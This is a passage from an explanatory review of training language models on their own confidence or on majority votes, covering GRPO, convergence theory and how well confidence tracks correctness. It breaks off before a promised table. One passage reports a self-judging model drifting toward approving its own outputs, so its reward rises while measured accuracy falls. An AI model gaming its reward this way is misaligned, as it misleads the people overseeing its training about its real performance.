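# Whether training a language model on its own confidence makes it more accurate where answers cannot be extracted or checked

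## What is confidence training, and which tasks leave nothing to check?

Confidence training is a way of improving a language model without labelled data or anyone grading its output. The model answers a set of prompts, a program uses the model's probabilities to measure its confidence in each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the more confident answers more likely. A closely related method rewards agreement instead. The model answers the same prompt many times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a point. Several research groups published versions of these two methods in the spring of 2025, and much of their evidence came from mathematics.

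Both ideas assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. It is easy to test in mathematics, where a program can extract a number from each response and compare it with an answer key. A program can't do that with a letter of advice, or with a simulation script whose correct output nobody knows yet.

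### How a model produces a response

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampler draws the next token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, repeating the process until the response ends. A complete response sampled during training is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the sampler always picks the top one.

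The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For text of normal length that product is very small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A confidence reward can be computed from the model's next-token distributions alone, without a second model or an answer key.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker, and GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that rollouts with high rewards become more probable. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) contrasts rewards from a learned judge, which imitates human preferences, with rewards from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. A reward set by an outside check of the latter kind is called a verifiable reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review,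 verifiable rewards work only where someone can objectively verify the output, and even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality.

The best-known example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with a trusted answer written in advance, called the reference answer. Pulling the final answer out of a long response is called answer extraction. In the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that this training raised an early version's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. They also acknowledge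 that the training left that version weak at writing and at answering open-domain questions.

The algorithm behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most of the label-free methods borrow. For each prompt it works like this:

1. The current model produces a group of G rollouts.
2. Each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
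4. Every token in rollout i inherits the advantage Aᵢ. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose two of eight rollouts on a problem are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

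The algorithm limits the size of updates in two ways. Clipping compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling, and stops crediting a change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and weighted the penalty at 0.04. Label-free experiments have often used smaller groups of rollouts and a lower penalty weight. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used 7 rollouts and a weight of 0.005. Agarwal and colleagues used 4 rollouts and a weight of 0.001, with a related algorithm that subtracts a baseline computed from the group's other rollouts.

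Replacing the checker with confidence changes what happens in step 3 when all eight rollouts are wrong. A verifiable reward gives them all zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Confidence scores almost never tie, so a confidence reward still trains the model towards the most confident of the wrong rollouts.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores. Four rollouts with confidence scores of 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 get exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. So GRPO ignores how unsure the model is about a prompt as a whole and uses only the relative differences among rollouts to that prompt. Confidence training therefore relies on the more confident of those rollouts tending to be more accurate.

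### The rewards that need no labels

Here pₜ is the model's next-token distribution at position t, yₜ is the token drawn there, T is the number of tokens in the rollout, and V is the vocabulary size. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

| Reward | Formula for one rollout | Needs answer extraction? |
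|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j) | No |
| Sequence log-probability | Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | No |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V·pₜ(j)) | No |
| Majority vote | 1 if the rollout's answer is the most common in the group, otherwise 0 | Yes |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so low entropy means high confidence, and the minus sign turns that into a reward. A vocabulary of only two tokens is enough to see how the measures behave. Take one position where the model gives the tokens probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another where it gives them 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms:

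- For (0.9, 0.1), entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. Self-certainty is −½ × (ln 1.8 + ln 0.2) = −½ × (0.588 − 1.609) = 0.511.
- For (0.5, 0.5), entropy is ln 2 = 0.693, the highest value two tokens allow. Self-certainty is −½ × (ln 1 + ln 1) = 0.

Both measures identify the same position as the confident one, but they behave differently when the probabilities are extreme. At (0.99, 0.01), entropy falls to 0.056, and it can't go below zero, so an entropy reward has little left to gain. Self-certainty jumps to 1.614 and has no upper limit. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so with a real vocabulary most of the score depends on how little probability the model gives to tokens it wouldn't have produced anyway.

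Sequence log-probability uses only the probability of the token that was sampled. At the (0.9, 0.1) position, it contributes −0.105 if the likely token was drawn and −2.303 if the unlikely one was. The average over many draws is −0.325, the negative of the entropy, so both rewards favor lower entropy, but sequence log-probability is noisier. Agarwal and colleagues expect sequence log-probability to suit shorter problems where a few lines of reasoning are all plausible, and token-level entropy to suit long chains of reasoning where the model could go wrong at any step.

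Agarwal and colleagues sum the score over tokens, which favours short answers because every extra token can only lower the sum. A rollout of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores −10.5, and one of 200 equally confident tokens scores −21.1. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the sum by the length, which gives both rollouts −0.105, and they note that this changes the original formula. Two experiments "with an entropy reward" may therefore have trained on different quantities. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less prone to favouring long outputs. Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO with the self-certainty score in place of the checker's verdict.

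Majority voting, the most common consensus reward, is computed from the text of the model's outputs. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model produces 64 rollouts, an extractor pulls the final answer out of each, and the most frequent answer is treated as correct. Training then uses 32 of the rollouts. If five rollouts end in 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, their rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is strictly a plurality vote, because the winning answer need not have more than half the votes. Agarwal and colleagues tested a softer form, in which a rollout's reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer.

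*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a software framework that implements several of these methods, treats the two families differently. For voting, it puts a temporary answer where the reference answer would go and runs the usual checking code. It skips the checker for entropy and self-certainty and passes a number directly to GRPO. Voting therefore has all the checker's requirements. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, identify the two that cause problems, a suitable extractor and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, and observe that many general tasks have neither. One variant in their survey, EMPO, relaxes the second requirement by grouping rollouts by meaning.

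All of these rewards encourage sharpening, which means shifting probability towards outputs the model already favours. None of them adds information from outside the model.

### Four kinds of task

Tasks fall into four kinds according to what a program can extract from a rollout, which limits what voting or a checker can do.

Some tasks end in a short answer that a program can extract. AIME problems are the standard example, since each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and multiple-choice science questions are another. For these tasks, confidence rewards are one option among several, including voting and, if someone has the answer key, verifiable rewards.

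Other tasks produce something a computer can run, but no tests exist. A research group asks for a script that simulates heat flow through a new alloy. The script runs and prints a temperature. A crash would have been informative, but a clean run proves very little, and two correct scripts may share hardly a line of code. Agarwal and colleagues make this argument about scientific coding, where a prompt often admits several plausible solutions and there is no answer to extract, and they call majority voting "inapplicable" there. (SciCode, a benchmark of research code, imitates this situation, though its makers did write tests.)

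A third group of tasks has a trusted reference answer, but no rule can match a response against it. For example, the reference might be a physician's written reply to a patient's question about stopping a drug. Exact matching would reject a good response that shared few words with the physician's, while counting shared words might well accept a dangerous one that differed only by a single "not".

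Other tasks have no reference answer at all, such as advising someone on whether to take a job in another city or writing a short story about a lighthouse. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that no single deterministic criterion captures success on open-ended tasks, because many different outputs can be valid and one output can satisfy part of a request while missing another part. *SARL* (2026) trains on open-ended questions with a different label-free reward. It leaves Zuo and colleagues' voting method out of its comparison on those questions, on the ground that voting needs binary correctness labels. That isn't quite right, because voting needs no labels, though it does need answers that a program can count, which a short story doesn't contain.

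Some tasks can be checked only in part. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A few lines of code could check all three requirements without a reference answer, but there is nothing to match the bullet points against to check whether they are good.

### No check in training, no check at evaluation

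A method can train a model without checking its answers, but finding out whether the training made the model more accurate always requires a check. People often say that such a method "works without labels" without distinguishing between training and evaluation.

Zuo and colleagues' study is a clear example of the first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the AIME questions themselves, with the answers withheld, and then used the answers to measure its accuracy, which rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues likewise trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the solutions and measured the results on benchmarks with answer keys or tests.

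Training can depend on correct answers even when the rewards don't. Agarwal and colleagues computed their rewards without labels, but they stopped each reinforcement learning run early based on results on a validation set. If those results were accuracies, as is usual, then correct answers helped decide which version of the model they reported. This small use of labels could matter a lot, because with rewards of this type accuracy may start to fall while the reward keeps rising, a stage known as collapse, and someone whose task has no answers at all would not know when to stop training.

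Dash and colleagues had a model write responses and then judge them, answering yes or no to each item on a checklist of requirements, and used its verdicts as the reward. This is not strictly a confidence reward, because it uses verdicts rather than token probabilities, but it has the same weakness, since the parameters being trained also compute the reward. They measured actual performance separately on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify. The reward rose while IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, which fits a judge drifting towards "yes" for nearly everything. Without the separate IFEval measurement, the run would have looked successful.

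Rising confidence isn't evidence of rising accuracy, because the training directly raises confidence. Evidence has to come from a measure that wasn't part of the reward, and which measures are available depends on the task.

| Task | Can rollouts vote by exact answer? | What a claim of higher accuracy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer that a program can extract | Yes | An answer key, withheld from training |
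| Runnable output, no tests | No | Hidden tests that someone writes for the evaluation |
| Reference answer, no matching rule | No | A grader, human or model, who compares the response with the reference |
| No reference answer | No | A rubric (a list of separate criteria for scoring a response) or human graders |

The lower rows give weaker evidence. Hidden tests can miss a bug, but a confident tone doesn't affect their results. It might sway a human reader or a language model that grades by rubric. Dash and colleagues warn that learned judges both approve bad responses and reject good ones. A three-point gain from a model judge is therefore weaker evidence than a three-point gain on an answer key.

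Most experiments simulate tasks that can't be checked by taking a benchmark that has answers or tests, hiding them during training, and using them again for scoring. There is hardly any other way to measure accuracy reliably. But even when the tests are good, such a benchmark contains only problems for which somebody managed to write an answer or a test, and a model's confidence may well be least trustworthy on the problems for which nobody could.

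## Why would making a model surer make it right more often?

Confidence and consensus rewards add no information from outside the model, so any gain in accuracy has to come from answers the model can already produce. The usual explanation is that a model's wrong answers vary more than its correct ones. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 40% of its rollouts and spreads the other 60% over a dozen wrong numbers, so that the right number is the most common answer. Training that moves all the probability to the most common answer would raise accuracy on that problem from 40% to 100%. If 45% of the rollouts had instead given the same wrong number, the same training would have reduced accuracy to zero.

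### From a reward to new probabilities

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is a rollout drawn from π, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the penalty and collecting terms turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

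Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* sum to one, and it doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best π is π*. The ideal update therefore multiplies each rollout's old probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales.

He and colleagues apply this formula to majority voting. With rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of a rollout that ends in the majority answer grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling, and the factor for every other rollout is 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one full update gives

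p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). With β = 1, if the majority answer starts at a probability of 0.40, its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81 and its probability rises to 0.64. A second round that starts from the updated model raises the probability to 0.83, and two more raise it to 0.93 and 0.97. In each round, the probabilities of all the other answers shrink by the same factor. If the right answer was a close second at 0.35, it falls to 0.21 after the first round and 0.10 after the second.

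The derivation updates the reference each round. If the reference stayed frozen and β were 1, the majority answer's probability would stop at 0.64. In practice, a frozen reference limits training very little because the penalty weights are so small. At *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion, although GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact number. Real training is slower because each gradient step makes only part of the full update.

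### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that repeating this process ends in certainty. The probability of the majority answer converges to 1, and the winning answer is the one that won the first vote. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the full update.

In the main text, the second assumption is only that the probability rises at every step, which isn't enough because a probability can keep rising and still level off at 0.7. The appendix uses the stronger version and shows that, near the end, each round multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1, full updates leave at most about 37% of the gap each round, while updates that go a tenth of the way leave at most about 94%.

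To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability. Within 50 steps all four had passed 98%, and the majority answer to each problem never changed.

Training normally uses far fewer rollouts, and the most common answer in a small sample may not be the model's most likely answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error for problems with two possible answers. The model's more likely answer is wrong if a single rollout is right less than half the time, and a finite vote adds sampling error. If a single rollout is right 60% of the time, a vote among 7 rollouts still picks the wrong answer in 29% of cases, and a vote among 63 does so in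 about 5%. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that when no answer is clearly the most likely, the winner of a small vote may change at random from one answer to another.

These errors don't change the average direction of training. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average update for two answers and three rollouts. If one answer has probability p, the average update to its log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. The average update is zero at one half, so when two answers are closely matched, training could favor either one.

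### The ceiling on accuracy

If training makes the model always give the answer it initially found most likely for each prompt, its final accuracy equals the share of prompts for which that answer was correct. Its average accuracy before training can be lower or higher.

Take two sets of 100 prompts. In set A, the right answer leads on 55 prompts with a probability of 0.63. On the other 45 it has 0.23, behind a wrong answer with 0.40. In set B, the right answer leads on only 30 prompts, with 0.45. On the other 70 it is a close second, with 0.35 against 0.40. Full updates with β = 1 then give these average accuracies:

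| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 45% | 51.4% | 53.9% | 55% |
| Set B | 38% | 35.2% | 32.6% | 30% |

In both sets, the average probability of the majority answer climbs to 100%.

The same ceiling applies to voting without any training. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that as the number of rollouts grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. They measured it with Llama-3.2-1B, a small instruct model, using 256 rollouts for each MATH-500 problem. A single rollout was right about 27% of the time, and the vote levelled off at 45%. Ideal consensus training on those problems could therefore add about 18 percentage points.

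Most of that 45% depends on the wrong answers being scattered. The right answer had a majority of the rollouts on only 20% of the problems. On the other 25%, it won with a minority because the wrong rollouts were split among different answers. On 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 rollouts was right. A checker could reward the right rollouts even when they are rare, whereas a vote trains the model away from them whenever a wrong answer is more common.

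The ceiling assumes that prompts don't affect each other, but in a real model they all share the same weights. Ding studies a simplified model in which each prompt has its own parameter and all prompts share one more, which could represent a general tendency toward short answers or toward a particular number. Each prompt's own parameter is trained only on that prompt, while the shared parameter is trained on all of them. With enough prompts, the shared parameter can outweigh the individual ones until the model gives the same answer to every prompt. Final accuracy can then be well below the ceiling.

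### What Huang and colleagues prove

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory for a reward that needs no vote: the log-probability of the whole response under the original model. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the likeliest response is NP-hard in the worst case. A model may therefore rate a response highly and still hardly ever sample it. Huang, Block and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge" and treat training as a way to make the model produce such responses more often.

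They define success with two tolerances, ε and δ. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the original model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it must produce that response at least nine times out of ten on at least 95% of prompts.

Huang and colleagues prove that two training methods get there. One samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes the model on it. The other is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as above. Both proofs have conditions:

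- **Realisability.** The family of models under training must contain the target that the method aims for.
- **Coverage.** The original model must give its likeliest response a reasonable probability. Huang and colleagues measure this by the average of one divided by that probability, and they show that in the worst case any method that learns by sampling needs a number of samples at least proportional to it, up to logarithmic factors.
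- **Margin** (for the reinforcement learning method only). The likeliest response must beat every other by a fixed factor.

Coverage is hard to achieve for long text. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Even if that is the likeliest response, the guarantee would require an impossible number of samples. Huang and colleagues relax the condition by also accepting responses that are nearly the likeliest, and they show that a method that explores deliberately can avoid the coverage condition for some families of models. But that method still requires a margin in probability between the likeliest response and the rest. Long text will seldom have one, because swapping a single synonym often gives a response that is almost as likely.

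These theorems show that the model converges to its most likely response, but they don't address whether that response is correct. Huang and colleagues describe the usefulness of that response as a "tacit assumption".

Their experiments support that assumption on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Picking the most likely of 50 sampled responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding (sampling at temperature zero) were mixed. Fine-tuning a small Microsoft model, Phi3.5-Mini, on its own most likely responses raised accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on competition mathematics but only 2% on grade-school problems. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, partly because the most likely responses were short and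 skipped the reasoning.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, state the assumption precisely with a formula. Suppose sharpening raises every response's probability to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. As α increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. For a single prompt, accuracy therefore rises only while the correct responses have a higher average log-probability than the incorrect ones. Voting instead requires the right answer to have the largest total probability across the responses that give it.

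### When the right answer has thirty wordings

When a question has no short answer, these two requirements can conflict. Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to stop a certain drug today. The correct advice is to reduce the dose gradually, and the model gives this advice a total probability of 0.60, spread over thirty wordings at 0.02 each. One wrong stock response, "Yes, you can stop whenever you feel better", has a probability of 0.10. The remaining 0.30 is spread over 300 rare responses at 0.001 each, all wrong in different ways.

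If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response and β = 1, then exp(r/β) is the response's own probability, so a full update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A second round, rewarded by the updated model's probabilities, raises the original probabilities to the fourth power, again rescaled. Voting over meanings follows the majority formula instead.

| | Correct advice | Stock wrong response | Everything else |
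|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sequence probability, one round | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Sequence probability, two rounds | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Vote over meanings, one round | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Vote over meanings, two rounds | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The correct advice is six times as probable as the stock response, but no single wording of it is a quarter as probable as the stock response. Rewarding sequence probability makes the thirty wordings compete with each other, so the stock response wins. With a gentler exponent of 1.5, the probability of the correct advice rises to 0.67 at first, because mild sharpening mostly removes rare responses. Dividing the log-probability by length also slows the process, but it doesn't change which response wins if all the responses are equally long.

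A vote over exact wordings has the same fault. Among 64 rollouts, the stock response would appear about six times and each correct wording about once. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) points out that exact voting also splits the vote between programs that implement the same algorithm with different variable names, and between proofs that reach the same result through different lemmas. The vote in the table works only if something can recognise that thirty different texts give the same advice.

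The problem also affects mathematics, where several lines of reasoning can lead to the same number. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three solutions with probability 0.2 each end in answer *a*, and one with probability 0.4 ends in answer *b*. Squaring each solution's probability and then adding gives 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for *a* and 0.16 for *b*, so *b* wins. Adding first and then squaring gives 0.36 for *a* and 0.16 for *b*, so *a* wins.

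Arzhantsev and colleagues propose sharpening when a model generates its answers, by first adding up each answer's probability over all lines of reasoning and then raising the total to a power. But their formula adds up only the reasoning that leads to the same answer string. When the answer itself can be worded in different ways, as with the advice about the drug, the formula still counts the thirty wordings as separate answers.

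Training on sequence probability also leaves a model with only one way to phrase its advice. A model trained by voting over meanings could still phrase it in thirty ways because, under He and colleagues' theorem, rollouts that share the majority answer keep their relative probabilities.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model, but it works on one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this isn't the same as sharpening whole responses. To weigh a possible next token, whole-response sharpening raises the probability of each full continuation to the power α and then adds the results. Low temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α.

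*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference between squaring the probabilities of whole responses and squaring those of individual tokens, rescaling in each case so that they sum to 1. Its example uses two-token responses made from the letters a and b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After an a, the next token is a with probability 0.9, and after a b, the two letters are equally likely. The responses aa, ab, ba and bb therefore have probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20, so a response starts with b with probability 0.40. Squaring whole-response probabilities lowers this to 0.213, while squaring token probabilities, which is equivalent to using a temperature of one half, lowers it only to 0.308. The first method lowers it more because the token after b is more uncertain than the token after a.

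For the patient's question, low temperature can give the right result where sequence sharpening fails. Suppose all thirty correct wordings begin with "No" and the stock response alone begins with "Yes". At the first token, "No" has a probability of 0.60 and "Yes" has 0.10, so lowering the temperature favours the correct advice. Even greedy decoding would begin with "No" and produce a correct wording, although the likeliest complete response is wrong. (Huang and colleagues show that greedy decoding is certain to find the likeliest response only when that response's probability is above one half.) But if the thirty wordings begin with thirty different tokens, the stock response has the likeliest first token, so lowering the temperature favours the wrong advice.

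Unlike a low temperature, token-level rewards such as low entropy score a whole rollout by how sharp its token distributions were. This lowers the reward for the correct advice, because choosing among thirty equally likely wordings adds ln 30, or about 3.4, to a rollout's total entropy on average, while the stock response adds nothing once it has begun. Over 100 tokens the difference is only 0.034 per token, but GRPO's rescaling can still turn it into a large advantage for the stock response.

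The theory for these rewards is less complete than the theory for voting. Zhang and colleagues show that rewards based on token entropy, self-certainty and length-normalised log-probability all make the model's distributions less spread out. For self-certainty and log-probability, the proofs assume a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every token in every context, which real networks don't have. He and colleagues give only a proof sketch for extending their convergence result to other rewards, and it assumes that more probable rollouts always get higher rewards. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for self-certainty. It also fails for token entropy, which the sketch covers, because two rollouts that differ only in their last token get the same entropy score even if one of those tokens was much less probable. A proof that training lowers entropy therefore doesn't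 establish which response the model will end up giving.

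## How well does confidence track correctness before any training?

On mathematics and science questions, a model's confidence is a fair guide to which questions it will answer correctly. It is a much weaker guide to which of its responses to a single question is correct. Confidence training needs that weaker ability, because GRPO compares a rollout only with other rollouts to the same prompt. Most studies of code compare programs written for different problems, so they leave the ability untested. (Nearly all the models below had already been through other training, such as instruction tuning. "Before" means before confidence training.)

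### Reading the statistics

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities have no linear relation. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error measures how far confidence scores are from actual accuracy. To compute it, a researcher sorts responses into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its responses that were correct, and averages the gaps.

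AUROC depends heavily on which responses are paired. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, so these scores would give GRPO no training signal.

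Calibration also doesn't show whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong answers to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 responses per question from nine instruct models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two mathematics benchmarks and two of general reasoning. They then compared right and wrong responses to the same question in pairs. The length-normalised probability of the response was higher for the right one in 59.0% of pairs. When the model was asked whether its response was correct, the probability it gave to a positive verdict was higher for the right one in 62.3%. Having the model state a verdict of 0 or 1 gave the best calibration of the methods they compared, but it was the worst at ranking the right response above the wrong one, at 52.2%.

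A reward based on response probability would favour the right response in 59 of 100 such pairs. That margin is thin, but it could add up over many updates. Since 59 is an average, confidence may still favour the wrong response more often than not on some questions, and training on those questions would do harm.

### Short answers in mathematics and science

Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and scored each response with four confidence measures. In all twenty combinations of model and measure, confidence separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ranking responses to the same question by confidence was close to chance on every measure.

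For two Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 4-26B, self-certainty (computed over the 20 most likely tokens) ranked responses better than entropy, which performed near or below chance. An entropy reward might therefore not push these models in a useful direction, even at the start of training.

Without any training, Zhou and colleagues also used confidence early in a response to decide how many responses each question needed, and confidence near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a plain vote among 256 responses, this raised accuracy only from 78.71% to 79.54% but generated 82.4% fewer tokens. The large reduction in tokens came from judging how many responses each question needed, which a GRPO reward can't do.

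Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported a less favourable result in *PRISM*. They compared the self-certainty of right and wrong responses to MATH-500 problems by Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, and found an effect size of 0.44. Their figures match the formula for AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, so correct responses tended to have slightly lower self-certainty than incorrect ones. A process reward model, a second model trained to grade reasoning step by step, reached 0.89.

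But when Ghimire and colleagues trained the same model on self-certainty, its accuracy rose sharply during the first pass through the data. Self-certainty may rank this model's responses to the same problem better than it ranks responses across different problems, which would be the opposite of the pattern in the five reasoning models. Or the early gain may have had little to do with picking out correct reasoning.

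*PRISM* says in its introduction that self-consistency (agreement among responses), token entropy and confidence all correlate only weakly with accuracy. The supporting plot covers token entropy, length-normalised log-probability and self-certainty, but not self-consistency. It shows that the rolling correlation between average reward and average accuracy over 300 training steps is near zero on average. This confirms that a rising reward isn't evidence of rising accuracy, but it gives little information about the model before training.

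In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted confidence and accuracy during their training runs. Both rose, which they took as support for using confidence as a reward. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so the plot can't show that the model was more confident in its correct responses than in its incorrect ones.

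*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that there is generally no clear difference between models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions.

### When should growing certainty mean growing accuracy?

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, consider the entropy of a model's probabilities, partway through its reasoning, for the final answers it might still give. Their assumption holds if, whenever another piece of reasoning lowers this entropy, the log-probability of the correct answer rises on average. They prove that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee this, since a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

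Testing the assumption directly would cost too much computation, so they measured something close to it. Along each line of reasoning, they correlated answer entropy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive value means that the model tended to become more certain and more correct together. These are some of their averages on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on competition algebra from MATH:

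| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruct | MATH, base | MATH, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction doesn't align confidence with correctness by itself, and that later training on correct reasoning strengthens the alignment. The Qwen base models are an exception on easy problems, which matters because many label-free experiments start from Qwen.

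Part of the pattern may reflect accuracy. If a model's confidence in its eventual answer always rises as it works, the correlation will be positive when that answer is right and negative when it is wrong, so a model that solves more problems will have a higher average correlation. More training doesn't always raise the correlation, since the lowest value in the comparison, −0.77 on MATH, belongs to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

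The condition is also hard to apply to other tasks. Computing answer entropy requires extracting and counting the final answers, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues say their framework suits problems with a definite end point better than creative writing.

### Picking the most confident of N responses

Best-of-N selection is a more practical test. It keeps the most confident of N responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues tried it with sequence log-probability as the measure of confidence. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the chosen response would be no more likely to be correct than a random one. The selection itself doesn't require extracting answers.

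Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) ran this test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A single response is the first one with an extractable answer, and the larger N is 64, except for LiveBench-Math, where it is 32. CRUXEval-O also has short answers, since it asks the model to predict the output of a piece of Python code.

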